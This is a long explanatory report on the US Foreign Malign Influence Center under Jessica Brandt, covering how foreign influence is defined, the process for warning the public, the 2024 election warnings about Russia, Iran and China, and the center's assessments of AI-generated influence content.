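# Jessica Brandt's leadership of the Foreign Malign Influence Center

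## The center, its mandate and Brandt's appointment

The Foreign Malign Influence Center was a small US government office that coordinated intelligence on hostile foreign attempts to sway American opinion, policy and elections. Jessica Brandt, who had studied such attempts at Washington think tanks, became its first full director in late 2023 and led it through the 2024 presidential election. The center was part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which Congress created in 2004 to coordinate the country's intelligence community. This community has 18 members, including ODNI itself, the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and part of the FBI. ODNI sets priorities for the other agencies and combines what they find, but does not run spies or intercept messages itself. ODNI's *Election Security* page describes its role in elections as "the bridge between foreign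 collection activities and domestic actions."

### Why Congress wanted one office

The center grew out of Russia's campaign in the 2016 presidential election. In a January 2017 joint assessment quoted by the Congressional Research Service, intelligence analysts called Russia's activities in 2016 "a significant escalation in directness, level of activity, and scope of effort." Evidence of such a campaign tends to be scattered across agencies. The NSA may have an intercepted message, the CIA a human source and the FBI the records of a hacked computer, so it's possible that no agency sees the whole campaign. In 2019 ODNI added an Election Threats Executive to coordinate the agencies' work on election security. But that job covered only elections, and foreign governments also try to influence legislators, universities and public opinion between elections.

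The Obama administration also had difficulty deciding what to tell voters in 2016, according to David Kirkpatrick, a New Yorker writer who reported on the center and was interviewed in Fresh Air's *This agency is trying to protect elections from adversaries* (2024). The head of the CIA briefed President Obama on the scale of the Russian effort that summer, but the administration did not disclose its full extent until after the vote. Kirkpatrick's best understanding was that Obama and his advisers feared a forceful warning would look like interference on behalf of Hillary Clinton.

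Congress addressed the coordination problem in section 5322 of Public Law 116-92, which became law on 20 December 2019. Under the provision, now codified as *Foreign Malign Influence Center* (50 U.S.C. 3059), the center draws analysts from every part of the intelligence community, including those with diplomatic and law enforcement functions. It has access to all the government's intelligence and other reporting on foreign malign influence. Its functions include serving as the government's primary organization for analyzing and integrating that intelligence, and giving policymakers and Congress assessments and warnings.

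The statute defines foreign malign influence broadly, as "any hostile effort" made by the government of a covered country, at its direction, on its behalf or with its substantial support. The effort must aim to influence, overtly or covertly, either U.S. public opinion or the policies and activities of federal, state or local government, including elections. Congress named Russia, Iran, North Korea and China as covered countries and let the center's director add others.

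The Director of National Intelligence (DNI) appoints the center's director, who reports to the DNI. The director may recommend responses to foreign malign influence when the President or the DNI asks for them, but the statutory section gives the director no power to carry them out. At least once a year, the director must also report to the House and Senate intelligence committees, the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on the center's most significant activities and any changes in law the director thinks necessary, including changes to protect privacy and civil liberties.

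The center began operating almost three years after the law was passed. After Avril Haines became DNI in 2021, a congressional committee official told CBS News that reviews of the center's size and structure were still in progress (*U.S. intelligence community to create center to address foreign malign influence*). ODNI's *Foreign Malign Influence Center* page dates the start of operations to 23 September 2022 (news reports variously date the center to 2021 or 2022). Three months later, Congress dropped "Response" from the original name, Foreign Malign Influence Response Center, and added the terms for closing it that became a point of dispute in 2025.

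The center had three units, which the Congressional Research Service describes in *The Intelligence Community's Foreign Malign Influence Center* (2024). Mission Management oversaw the agencies' collection and analysis on foreign malign influence and looked for gaps in coverage. Analytic Integration drew on all the agencies to write warnings and assessments. Partner Engagement worked with the rest of government, civil society and private companies. The center also led the process for warning the targets of foreign operations. The Election Threats Executive moved into the center in 2022.

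### Influence and interference

In practice the center worked with a definition that differs somewhat from the one in the statute. In its first *FMI Primer* (2024), a public explainer from April of that year, the center counted foreign influence as malign if it had at least one of four characteristics and aimed to divide Americans, weaken confidence in democratic institutions or bend US policy. The four are:

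- subversive, meaning that it is intended to undermine the United States, its institutions or the will of its people;
- undeclared, meaning that it hides a foreign country's hand;
- coercive, meaning that it puts pressure on people or groups to favor a foreign country;
- criminal, meaning that it breaks US law.

This definition is broader than the statute's because it includes non-state actors such as criminal groups. It is also more exact. An ambassador who argues openly against a bill is doing ordinary diplomacy, even if the argument is unwelcome, and the four tests give a reason to exclude such cases that the word "hostile" alone does not.

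The center's *FMI Primer* (October 2024) also distinguishes election influence from election interference. Influence means efforts by a foreign government to shape the outcome or undermine democratic processes, while interference means efforts to "degrade or disrupt" the country's ability to hold an election.

Iran's 2020 operation is a good example of influence that can at first look like interference. Iranian operatives stole voter information and, as Kirkpatrick recounted, sent Democrats emails that appeared to come from the Proud Boys, a far-right group, and that threatened them with violence unless they voted for Donald Trump. The intelligence community still assessed that no foreign government attempted to interfere in the 2020 election, since the emails tried to sway voters without tampering with the voting itself.

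A cyberattack that took a county's election systems offline on polling day, for example, would be interference. The intelligence community reported no attempt at interference in 2020 or 2022, and the closest activity in the 2024 campaign was reconnaissance. That July, an intelligence official told The Washington Times (2024) that foreign actors had scanned networks related to election infrastructure but had not tried to prevent the country from conducting an election.

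### Brandt's appointment

Brandt came from outside the intelligence agencies. She had been policy director of the Artificial Intelligence and Emerging Technology Initiative at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. Her research dealt with foreign interference, digital authoritarianism and what new technologies mean for liberal democracies, according to ODNI's *Director, Foreign Malign Influence Center* biography. Before her Brookings role, she led policy and research at the Alliance for Securing Democracy.

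In the autumn of 2022, Brandt published a comparative study of how autocracies manipulate information, an article with Zack Cooper on how Russian and Chinese coercion differ, and a piece with Valerie Wirtschafter on American podcasters who spread Kremlin narratives about the sabotage of the Nord Stream gas pipelines (Brookings Institution, 2023). In May 2023 she testified before a Senate Foreign Relations subcommittee. While at Brookings she also argued to lawmakers that the United States needed its own information strategy, built on truthful information.

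ODNI appointed Brandt in late 2023, and the news came out the following March in The Record's *ODNI appoints new election security leader ahead of presidential race*. Until her appointment, the center had had only an acting director. Brandt was an outsider with a public record on the subject, and ODNI paired her with a career employee who served as her deputy and coordinated election work as Election Threats Executive. The Record put the center's staff at roughly a dozen, which was tiny for so broad a mandate.

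### How the government decides to warn

Much of the center's election work in 2024 was notification, which means warning the public or a particular target that a foreign influence operation is under way. The steps below follow ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public*, with details officials gave reporters in June 2024.

1. Analysts anywhere in the intelligence community flag suspicious foreign activity that they come across in their ordinary work. The agencies' election security leads, who are career officials, decide whether to nominate it for review, as The Washington Times (2024) reported.
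2. ODNI convenes a Credibility Assessment Group of experts from several intelligence agencies, who examine the sourcing. If the intelligence fails here, the process stops.
3. ODNI passes the assessment to an Experts Group. Its members are senior representatives of the intelligence agencies in the first group and of the Departments of Defense, Justice, Treasury and Homeland Security. They recommend a public notification, a private one or none.
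4. For a public notification, the DNI convenes a Leaders Group. On it sit the Attorney General, four cabinet secretaries (Defense, Homeland Security, State and Treasury) and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect election systems. They decide whether to go ahead, what form the notice takes and which agency issues it.

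The Congressional Research Service lists a slightly different membership for the Experts Group, which includes the State Department and CISA. The difference is probably smaller than it looks, since CISA is part of Homeland Security and the State Department has its own intelligence bureau. According to Nextgov's *ODNI assigns two officials to lead intelligence coordination on election threats* (2026), the Election Threats Executive typically oversees the group.

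Officials said the whole sequence took about a week on average but could take less than 24 hours. Meetings became more frequent as the election approached. An ODNI official told CyberScoop that the agencies' election leads were meeting twice a week by September 2024. According to Kirkpatrick, the Experts Group was meeting at least four times a week by the end of October.

The process keeps political appointees out of the early stages but gives them the final decision on anything public. Kirkpatrick's sources told him that in the previous two years the leaders had never significantly changed a recommendation from the experts. That is somewhat reassuring, but it covers only one administration's appointees, and nothing in the published process requires their successors to act the same way. Kirkpatrick also thought the arrangement had gaps, since a DNI can still discuss foreign threats on television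 without involving any of these groups.

At a hearing in May 2024, Marco Rubio, then the senior Republican on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said he had no clear understanding of who was in charge, according to CyberScoop. He also expected that if a warning hurt one side, its supporters would ask whether the government itself was interfering. According to a story carried by The Cyber Post, an ODNI official responded to criticism that the framework was a "bureaucratic nightmare" by telling reporters that the agencies ought to act "thoughtfully and carefully".

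After leaving government, Brandt set out the criteria in an interview for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Are We Ready?*. The intelligence has to be credible, specific and actionable, and the conduct has to be foreign and malign. She defined "malign" with the same four words as the center's primer. Officials also consider whether disclosure would help the adversary, because a government announcement can draw attention to an operation that almost nobody had noticed. Kirkpatrick's list includes severity, which Brandt did not mention. Officials told him that they judge the severity of the intelligence, not of the falsehood being spread.

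Brandt said that the criteria date from Trump's first term, and the published record mostly supports this. The Trump administration released the framework in November 2019. Lyngaas reported in *U.S. officials release framework for notifying public of foreign interference in elections* that one key factor was whether disclosure would deter the activity and protect the public or would "re-amplify the adversary's message", which is nearly the same as the last of Brandt's tests. According to C4ISRNET (2019), the 2019 version already had a group of experts and a meeting of principals under the DNI. ODNI's later overview keeps that structure and widens the subject from foreign interference to "foreign malign influence and interference operations".

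The exact list is harder to date. The factors ODNI has published include specificity, the protection of sources and methods, and whether a notice would make the operation less effective. ODNI presents this list as incomplete, and it does not include "actionable" or "severe". The public evidence for those two is what officials, including Brandt, have told interviewers.

### Attribution and the two kinds of notice

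The "foreign" criterion matters most legally. At a Council on Foreign Relations meeting, *Foreign Influence and Democratic Governance* (2025), Brandt said that the intelligence community's work "starts and ends" with attribution, meaning identifying who is behind an operation. If a voter in Ohio accuses a candidate of taking bribes in a social media post, the First Amendment protects the post (libel aside), and intelligence agencies have no role in the matter. If a Russian intelligence officer posts the same words under an invented American name, the post is foreign malign influence. The classification does not depend on whether the accusation is true, and the center stated in its April primer that it did not evaluate the truth of foreign actors' messaging.

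The agencies therefore do not watch social media for suspicious posts, since most of what they would see is Americans talking. Brandt gave this as the reason when people asked her, as they often did, why they had heard about a foreign campaign from Microsoft before they heard about it from the government. Her own study of podcasters started from what Americans were saying, so her staff at the center probably could not have done the same project.

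Another consequence is that officials issue no warning about an operation nobody can attribute, however damaging it may be. Officials told reporters this in June 2024, according to ABC News' *Presidential election a prime target for foreign disinformation, intelligence officials say*. This gives foreign governments a good reason to use influence-for-hire firms, which run such operations for clients and make the clients harder to trace.

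Cases are harder when a voter in Ohio shares a Russian officer's post, because the voter's speech is protected but the operation behind the post is still the government's concern. Officials can partly address this by notifying people privately. Brandt said that officials could go directly to the target of an operation or to its "conduit", the person or organization it passes through, so that the target or conduit could protect itself.

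Private notices are also much easier to issue because the Leaders Group need not meet. The FBI or the Department of Homeland Security delivers them on the Experts Group's recommendation. Both agencies separately notify victims of hacking under older rules. Haines told senators in May 2024 that most notifications were non-public, and that public ones were appropriate where they would make the influence operation less effective (*DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, 2024). As of June, the government had issued only one public warning under the framework, about the Iranian emails of 2020. ODNI would not say how many private briefings it had given, but in October officials told Fortune (2024) that the number had tripled. Outsiders cannot judge whether those briefings helped, since neither the recipients nor the contents are public.

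A public notification is harder because it can spread the story it is meant to counter and will probably help one side in the campaign. Brandt's response was to issue routine updates as well. ODNI published these general election updates 100, 45, 30 and 15 days before the vote and announced the schedule beforehand, so that their timing would not look like a reaction to events in the campaign. Brandt compared the updates to describing the climate, and a standalone notification to saying that a storm had arrived.

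## The 2024 public warnings about Russia, Iran and China

The routine updates began on 9 July 2024, when Haines announced them and officials from ODNI, the FBI and CISA briefed reporters. ODNI published further updates on 29 July, 6 September, 23 September, 7 October and 21 October. Every update gave the conclusions of the intelligence community as a whole. The officials at the briefings spoke anonymously, so outsiders can't tell whether Brandt was among them.

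### What each update added

The first update was broad. GovConWire's *IC Gearing Up to Fight New Election Security Threats* quotes ODNI as calling Russia the "primary threat" and saying China was approaching the presidential race "more cautiously". The Washington Times (2024) reported on 10 July that, according to an ODNI official, Russian actors planned to use social media covertly to sway opinion in swing states and weaken support for Ukraine. One Russian organization had also tried to reach Americans through encrypted messaging channels.

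The official would not name the candidate Russia preferred, saying only that the agencies had "not observed a shift in Russia's preferences" from past elections (Landay and Goudsward, 2024, *US intelligence official indicates Russia prefers Trump as election victor*). Since the agencies had found that Moscow tried to help Trump in both 2016 and 2020, this implied that Russia still preferred him. The official said Moscow chooses largely by a candidate's position on further aid to Ukraine. Trump's press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, replied that when Trump was president, Russia and other adversaries had feared how the United States would respond.

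An official said China was "holding fire" on the presidential race because Beijing thinks both parties want to contain it, according to WRTV's *Intelligence officials warn Russia is a 'preeminent threat' to US elections*.

The 29 July update was mostly about how foreign governments concealed their influence operations. In ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late-July 2024* (2024), the agencies reported that Moscow was using influence-for-hire firms based in Russia, and that Chinese government bodies had worked with a technology company to improve their covert online operations. Such firms know how to reach an audience, have less bureaucracy than a government, and make operations harder to attribute.

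ODNI also reported that foreign governments relied on "witting and unwitting Americans" to spread their messages. An official said in CBS News' *Iran trying to undercut Trump campaign and Russia doing opposite* that they do this because they calculate that Americans are more likely to believe other Americans than obvious foreign propaganda.

In early September, the Justice Department charged two employees of RT, a Russian state broadcaster, with funneling almost $10 million to an online content company in Tennessee, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Interference Interrupted*. The company's commentators apparently did not know where the money came from, according to Good Morning America's *Foreign actors 'ramping up' influence campaigns as the election draws closer*. The government also seized 32 web domains linked to Doppelgänger, a separate Russian campaign, and sanctioned ten people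 and two organizations.

ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Early September 2024* (2024), released within days on 6 September, stated that RT had built networks of American and other Western personalities to spread Russia-friendly narratives. It also stated that RT and two other Russian organizations were supporting efforts to favor "the former President" and hurt "the Vice President", which the official had only implied in July. Vladimir Putin had just said that he supported Kamala Harris, who had replaced Joe Biden as the Democratic candidate, but officials told reporters to discount his statement.

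According to ODNI's 7 October update, *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024), Russia wanted voters to elect congressional candidates who would oppose aid to Ukraine, while China worked against candidates of either party whom it saw as threats to its core interests, especially over Taiwan. The agencies had not seen Iran try to influence any race below the presidential one. They thought Cuba had almost certainly considered targeting some candidates.

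By October the agencies' assessments amounted to the following.

| | Russia | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Weaken the United States and its support for Ukraine | Stoke discord and avoid worse tensions with Washington | Protect core interests, especially over Taiwan, and make democracy look chaotic |
| Presidential race | Preferred Trump | Preferred Harris | No attempt to influence it |
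| Other races | For congressional candidates expected to oppose Ukraine aid | No activity seen | Against candidates of either party seen as threats |
| Main methods | Influence-for-hire firms, RT, imitation news sites, recruited commentators, fabricated videos | Hacking and leaking, false online personas, encouragement and money for protesters | Small-scale social media activity, ties with state and local officials |

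### How the account of Iran changed

Between July and October, the assessments of Russia and China became more explicit but otherwise hardly changed, while the assessment of Iran did change. In June an official had said that Iran would probably act as a "chaos agent", according to the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence community aware of more foreign election interference threats*, and officials used the same phrase on 9 July. That day Haines also warned, in ODNI's *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines on Recent Iranian Influence* (2024), that people tied to Iran's government had posed as activists online, encouraged protests over the war in Gaza and given some protesters money. She added that Americans who joined the protests were expressing their views in good faith.

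Three weeks later ODNI reported that Tehran was working to influence the presidential race, probably to avoid an outcome that would increase tensions with the United States. Officials again avoided naming Trump and pointed reporters to their findings on the 2020 election, when Iran had tried to undercut his campaign. So Russia and Iran were working against each other in the American election while cooperating closely over the war in Ukraine.

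On 19 August ODNI, the FBI and CISA jointly attributed a hack of the Trump campaign to Iran, and said that Iranians had also sought access to people close to the Democratic campaign. On 18 September the agencies disclosed that the hackers had emailed excerpts of stolen Trump material to people then working with Biden's campaign. The agencies had no information that anyone replied. In October *The War on America's 2024 Elections* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, credited mainstream reporters with declining to publish the stolen material. The foundation saw this as progress since 2016.

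The hackers sent those emails in late June and early July, around the time of the first update, so the description of Iran as a "chaos agent" was already incomplete when officials used it on 9 July. The public record doesn't show when the agencies learned of the emails. Microsoft's *Iran steps into US election 2024 with cyber-enabled influence operations* (2024) appeared ten days before the government's attribution.

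By 6 September, ODNI was saying that Iran was making a greater effort than in past elections, and on 7 October it said explicitly that Iran preferred Harris.

### The voting itself, and the weeks after

Throughout these months officials repeated that they had seen no foreign government try to disrupt the voting. ODNI wrote in September that changing a federal result without detection would be very difficult, because the election system is decentralized and officials monitor it and audit the count afterward. It also warned of "perception hacking", in which a foreign government falsely claims to have interfered. Such a claim can damage confidence in the election without any access to a voting machine, so officials had good reason to keep repeating that they had seen no attempt at disruption.

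The agencies worried more about what would happen after the polls closed. On 16 October, Haines declassified a National Intelligence Council memorandum, *Foreign Threats to US Elections After Voting Ends in 2024* (2024). The council, which coordinates analysis across the agencies, expected China, Iran and Russia to keep undermining confidence in the result. It thought they would probably not try to alter vote counts, since they could not affect the federal outcome without being detected and would risk retaliation.

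The council was more concerned about the steps between the count and the inauguration. Some states require officials to certify results, or electors to meet, in person by a fixed date, and don't allow virtual meetings. Violent protests or threats that kept people out of a building could therefore delay the process even if every vote was counted correctly.

The memorandum gave examples of attempts to get Americans to protest. In January 2024 a unit of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, tried to recruit an American, who probably didn't know whom they were dealing with, to organize protests. In May and June Iran's intelligence ministry offered another American money to travel to a pro-Palestinian protest in Washington. By February Iranian hackers had also accessed a domain linked to one state's elections division and probably obtained voter registration data.

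Five days after the declassification, ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) reported that the agencies were "increasingly confident" that Russian actors were considering, and in some cases carrying out, operations timed with the election. Some of these aimed to incite violence. The agencies thought Iran might try the same, as it had in December 2020 with a website containing death threats against US election officials. The update also said Russia was behind a false accusation against Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president.

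Polling places in several states received bomb threats on Election Day that proved to be hoaxes and came from Russian email addresses, according to a December memo from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (2024). Georgia's secretary of state said that an unspecified foreign state had probably attacked the website where voters request absentee ballots. If a government was behind the bomb threats, they would seem to meet the center's own definition of interference. But Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, cautioned that the email addresses alone did not implicate the Russian government. She also reported no material effect on election infrastructure, according to PolitiFact.

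### One warning from start to finish

The Pennsylvania ballot video prompted the clearest example of a public warning about a single piece of content. It shows a man's hands opening what look like mail ballots from Bucks County, a closely contested area north of Philadelphia. He tears up the ballots marked for Trump, cursing, and keeps the ones for Harris.

A group of linked accounts posted the video at about 3 p.m. on Thursday 24 October, according to Perez, Lyngaas and colleagues in *US intelligence assesses Russian operatives behind fake video showing Pennsylvania ballots being destroyed*. Residents complained, and the police chief of Yardley, the borough named on a sticky note in the video, called the district attorney. Local officials debunked it within three hours, Goldin, Catalini and Swenson (2024) reported in *Russian actors made fake video depicting mail-in ballots for Trump being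 destroyed*.

Several details indicated that the video was fake. Its envelopes are glossy, while the real ones are matte and a different shade of green. None of the envelopes in the video carried a voter's return address. State law also forbids officials to open mail ballots before 7 a.m. on Election Day, which was still 12 days away. The county's election board, made up of two Democrats and one Republican, issued a joint denial. The county Republican committee issued its own, and its chair told CNN she did so because worried people were calling from well beyond Pennsylvania.

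Darren Linvill, who studies Russian campaigns at Clemson University, publicly linked the video to a Russian network that researchers call Storm-1516. His main evidence was that the first account to post it had also launched earlier Storm-1516 stories.

On Friday 25 October, ODNI (2024), the FBI and CISA stated that Russian actors had "manufactured and amplified" the video. They based this judgment on information available to the intelligence community and on earlier Russian operations, and noted that local officials had already debunked the video. The whole sequence took about a day, while officials had said that a notification took a week on average. Local officials could check the video's authenticity because they knew what their own envelopes looked like, which left the federal agencies to attribute it. The video had already spread widely, so a federal statement was unlikely to draw much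 more attention to it.

The statement was only two paragraphs long. The Washington Times (2024) pointed out on 28 October that the agencies did not say where the video had circulated or which Russians were responsible. Readers therefore had to trust the agencies or rely on Linvill, who had explained his evidence.

The video was almost certainly staged with a human actor, although Just Security, a law and policy website, has called it a deepfake. Tuquero (2024), in *Video doesn't show election worker ripping ballots in a Pennsylvania county*, consulted two specialists in media forensics. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, found no signs of AI generation and suspected that the video was "simply staged". Siwei Lyu of the University at Buffalo knew of no publicly available model that could produce such believable hand movements. Linvill added that Storm-1516 routinely hires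 actors from the immigrant community in St. Petersburg. The network uses both actors and deepfakes, according to VIGINUM, a French government agency that examined 77 of its operations. The federal agencies called the video "manufactured", which could describe either method.

The Russian operations continued despite exposure. On 1 November ODNI (2024) and its partners attributed to Russia a video of supposed Haitian immigrants voting illegally in Georgia. On 4 November they also attributed to Russia a fake interview about election fraud in Arizona.

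### Was this unprecedented, and who praised it?

Brandt's biography for the Council on Foreign Relations credits the center with an "unprecedented public communications strategy" that gave Americans more information than in any earlier election and won praise from both parties.

The record supports the claim that public warnings increased in 2024. CISA's *Election Threat Updates* lists five joint statements on particular foreign activities between 19 August and 4 November 2024, compared with the single public notification of 2020. The agencies did not specify which of the five went through the formal notification process, so the comparison is slightly inexact. There were also six general updates and the declassified memorandum. Private warnings had doubled by late July compared with the 2022 election cycle, officials said in an Associated Press story carried by The Business Journal (2024).

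The 2024 strategy greatly expanded a practice from 2020. In July and August of that year, William Evanina, then the government's top counterintelligence official, published two general statements on Russia, China and Iran, and the second described which candidates those countries opposed. The 2024 warnings were more numerous, followed a fixed schedule and gave much more detail.

The claim about praise from both parties is weaker. Mark Warner, the Democratic chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, called the first briefing "a strong step" toward the openness he had long wanted (Senator Mark Warner's office, *Senate Intel Chairman Warner on Threat Landscape Briefing*, 2024). Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, commended the agencies for their transparency (YubaNet, *Himes Statement on ODNI Election Security Update*, 2024). Comparable public praise from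 Republicans in Congress is harder to find. The best-known Republican comment, Rubio's complaint in May that he didn't know who was in charge, came before the updates began. In July, Leavitt replied by attacking Biden's record rather than the agencies' conduct.

The first two joint statements concerned an attack on Trump's campaign, which counts against any suspicion that the warnings served the Democrats. The German Marshall Fund, a Washington policy institute, judged the government's public response to Iran "just as robust" as its response to Russia. In Bucks County, local Republicans and America PAC, Elon Musk's pro-Trump group, also denounced the ballot video as fake, although some Republicans on X had at first treated it as alarming.

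### The effect on voters

Nobody knows how many votes these operations changed, if any. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies concluded in December that foreign campaigns had "failed to achieve measurable results", which is weaker than finding that they had no effect. It acknowledged that the effect is hard to measure, since even a viral post may not influence the people who see it.

Estimates of reach also vary. New Hampshire Public Radio's *Russia is behind fake video of ballots being destroyed, U.S. officials say* (2024) reported that the Bucks County video had hundreds of thousands of views on X, while RFE/RL reported millions across several platforms. OPB's *Foreign influence efforts reached a fever pitch during the 2024 elections* (2024) noted that other Russian election videos were still on X a week after the vote. A view count doesn't show whether viewers believed the video, already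 distrusted voting by mail or found it through a post calling it fake. The intelligence agencies don't monitor Americans' posts, so they are badly placed to find out.

The effect of the warnings is just as hard to isolate. In Bucks County, the election board, both local parties, an academic and three federal agencies called the video false within about a day. The X user who had made it popular deleted the post and shared other posts calling the video fake.

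## What the center said about generative AI, and how it has held up

On 12 September 2023, while still at Brookings, Brandt said on the Council on Foreign Relations podcast *AI's Impact on the 2024 U.S. Elections, With Jessica Brandt* that generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) would "turbocharge" existing problems more than create a new kind of problem. Her view was broader than the public debate about AI before the 2024 election, which was mostly about deepfakes (realistic videos or recordings that AI has generated or altered).

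Brandt told the Council on Foreign Relations that she saw four kinds of harm from generative AI, one of which was deepfakes themselves. She expected people to quickly debunk a fake of a presidential candidate, and worried more about fakes of obscure targets, such as a "leaked" phone call in which a local election official seems to admit to fraud.

Another was volume. Researchers found many early bots because the accounts posted the same text over and over, but AI can word every post differently. Because AI text takes little effort to produce, a propagandist can also easily run A/B tests, publishing two versions of a message, keeping the one that gets more clicks and trying again.

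She also expected more personal persuasion, such as an automated phone call that adapts its pitch to the concerns a voter raises. Rival candidates would not hear these messages, so they could not answer them. But she thought the most important harm was that people could stop believing the truth is knowable once they knew that anything might be fake.

Brandt expected Russia to use AI to swamp congressional inboxes and public comment systems. China had been bad at understanding distant societies, and she thought AI might help it improve. She called all of this conjecture.

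### The judgement of September 2024

A year later, with Brandt in office, ODNI published its *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* on 23 September. In it, the intelligence agencies judged that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations", but they had not so far seen it "revolutionize" those operations. This is close to what Brandt had said at Brookings, though outsiders can't tell how much of the wording was hers.

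The agencies wrote that the risk from foreign AI content depended on whether foreign actors could do three things:

- get past the restrictions built into many AI tools, and stay undetected;
- develop sophisticated models of their own;
- target and spread the content strategically.

The first two abilities look like alternatives. A company that runs a chatbot can program it to refuse certain requests and can close the accounts of people who misuse it. A government with a good model on its own computers avoids both restrictions. Both alternatives still require the third ability, since a convincing fake does little harm if nobody sees it.

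A senior ODNI official told reporters that foreign actors were behind in all three areas, according to CyberScoop's *Adversaries' generative AI use isn't fooling the masses*. Officials gave few details and declined to discuss the content's reach or impact. They said the content was less believable than one might expect and that detection tools often caught it, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because analysts can't count the fakes their tools missed.

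Russia had made the most AI content about the election, in text, images, audio and video. Some of it imitated prominent Americans or was about them. The content supported Trump, attacked Harris and focused on divisive issues such as immigration, but ODNI noted that not all of it had spread widely.

Iranian actors used AI to help write social media posts and articles for fake news sites, in English and Spanish. They targeted voters across the political spectrum with content about the candidates and subjects like the war in Gaza.

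Pro-China actors used AI-generated news anchors and fake accounts with AI-generated profile pictures to stir up arguments over drugs, immigration and abortion. The agencies did not think these efforts were meant to influence the outcome of the US election. China may have had the means to do more but held back, since CyberScoop reported that China had run an extensive AI influence operation during Taiwan's elections earlier that year.

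### "Is it AI?" and "Who made it?"

The same update described Russian fakes that needed little or no AI. In one video, a woman claims that Harris injured her in a hit-and-run. The agencies assessed that Russian influence actors had staged the video, and officials told reporters that it did not use AI. Microsoft's *MTAC Election Report 4* had already attributed it to Storm-1516, the network later linked to the Bucks County ballots. The network used an on-screen actor and spread the story through a website that was only a few days old and made to look like a San Francisco news outlet. Because the footage was not synthetic, even a perfect AI detector would not have helped viewers learn that the story was false or that Russians were behind it.

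It was less clear whether the false accusation against Walz in October involved AI. A man in a video claimed to be a former student of Walz's and accused him of sexual misconduct. Klepper (2024), in *Russian operatives are targeting Tim Walz*, reported that a former employer of the real man confirmed to the Associated Press that the person on screen was an impostor. Some researchers saw possible signs of AI, but federal officials said only that the content showed several indications of manipulation.

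The agencies attributed the content to Russia without publicly settling whether AI had made it. ODNI based the attribution on newly available intelligence and on signs of manipulation that matched earlier Russian tactics.

Brandt calls these two questions authentication and attribution. In a November 2025 Council on Foreign Relations interview, *AI, Espionage, and Influence, With Jessica Brandt*, she recalled "enormous" demand from policymakers to know whether an item was real. She thought it mattered more whether a foreign government was behind it, and why. That is the right priority for an intelligence agency, but a voter probably wants to know first whether the accusation is true, and neither authentication nor attribution fully answers that.

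### How the agencies checked suspicious media

According to the Council on Foreign Relations' biography *Jessica Brandt*, the center built a process under her leadership for using the intelligence community's media forensics against AI-enabled campaigns aimed at US elections. Haines described the main parts of such a process to senators in May 2024 but did not say who set it up.

Analysts working on election security could quickly reach media forensics experts through an intelligence community group devoted to authentication. The group consulted specialists inside and outside government and used tools including Semantic Forensics, a technology from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. State and local officials could ask through the FBI for help with an item they suspected was synthetic or manipulated, if it also broke a law or had a tie to a foreign actor.

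Haines's example from abroad shows why speed mattered. Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, someone released a fake recording of a candidate discussing how to rig the vote. Others quickly showed it was fake, but Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the 48 hours before an election, so news organizations struggled to get the correction out. The candidate lost a very close election, although this doesn't show the recording was the reason.

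The center prepared for such cases in a "summer of exercises", some of which involved spotting deepfakes, according to a story carried by The Cyber Post. Officials told The Washington Times that the center was developing proprietary and commercial tools to judge whether content was synthetic or manipulated. They also exchanged information with technology companies on authentication and attribution.

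The Walz case gives the best public view of the process in use. Lyngaas's *US intel assesses Russian operatives behind fake video* reported that analysts worked over a weekend to examine the material, which included manipulated audio. Defense One's *Adversaries will aim to 'stoke societal unrest' after Election Day, officials warn* (2024) cited an official as saying that they used a combination of internal and commercial tools. Social media users and researchers had already disputed the video by then. There is no public record of how many other items the agencies examined or how often their tools were wrong, so it's hard to say how well the process worked.

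### Brandt's later view and the GoLaxy documents

In the 2025 interview, Brandt described three trends that make foreign influence harder to counter. More countries and non-state actors are interested in it. More of the work goes through influence-for-hire firms. And generative AI, together with the analysis of large data sets, makes operations both better and harder to trace. Haines had described the same three trends to senators in 2024, so this was the intelligence community's view as well as Brandt's.

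Brandt emphasized how the trends combine. She told the Council on Foreign Relations that she was "at least as worried" about a more skillful China as about deepfakes. China's influence operations had been "ham-handed", but the country could use data analysis to learn what particular groups think, then A/B test endless variations of AI-written messages. She had made nearly the same point in 2023, and her time in office seems to have made her more concerned.

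Her main example was GoLaxy, a Beijing company founded in 2010 by a research institute of the state-controlled Chinese Academy of Sciences. According to The Record's *The GoLaxy papers*, in April 2025 a colleague sent Brett Goldstein of Vanderbilt University, a former government technologist, a link to 399 pages of what appeared to be the company's internal documents. Goldstein studied them with Brett Benson, a Vanderbilt political scientist who speaks Mandarin and was at first very skeptical. In September the university opened a public archive, Goldstein and Benson's *The GoLaxy Documents*.

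The documents describe a "Smart Propaganda System" that collects social media posts, builds profiles of individuals and tracks shifts in opinion. It is supposed to produce messages that support Beijing's views or answer its critics. Benson told The Record that the system's AI personas looked and interacted like real people and could adapt to a target. The New York Times' *China Turns to A.I. in Information Warfare* (2025) reported that the company claimed to collect four million posts from X, along with 1.8 million articles a day from the Chinese platform WeChat.

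GoLaxy appears to have concentrated on China, Hong Kong and Taiwan. It identified about 180,000 Twitter accounts while trying to counter opposition to Hong Kong's 2020 national security law. In December 2023, it recommended messages to exploit divisions in Taiwan before the island's election. Its Taiwan database holds about 23 million household registration records, roughly one per resident, according to an analysis by the Taipei research group Doublethink Lab described in The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026).

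GoLaxy also claimed to have profiles of 117 current and former members of Congress and to track more than 2,000 other American public figures. Former US officials told The New York Times that they had seen no evidence of an influence operation by the company in the United States.

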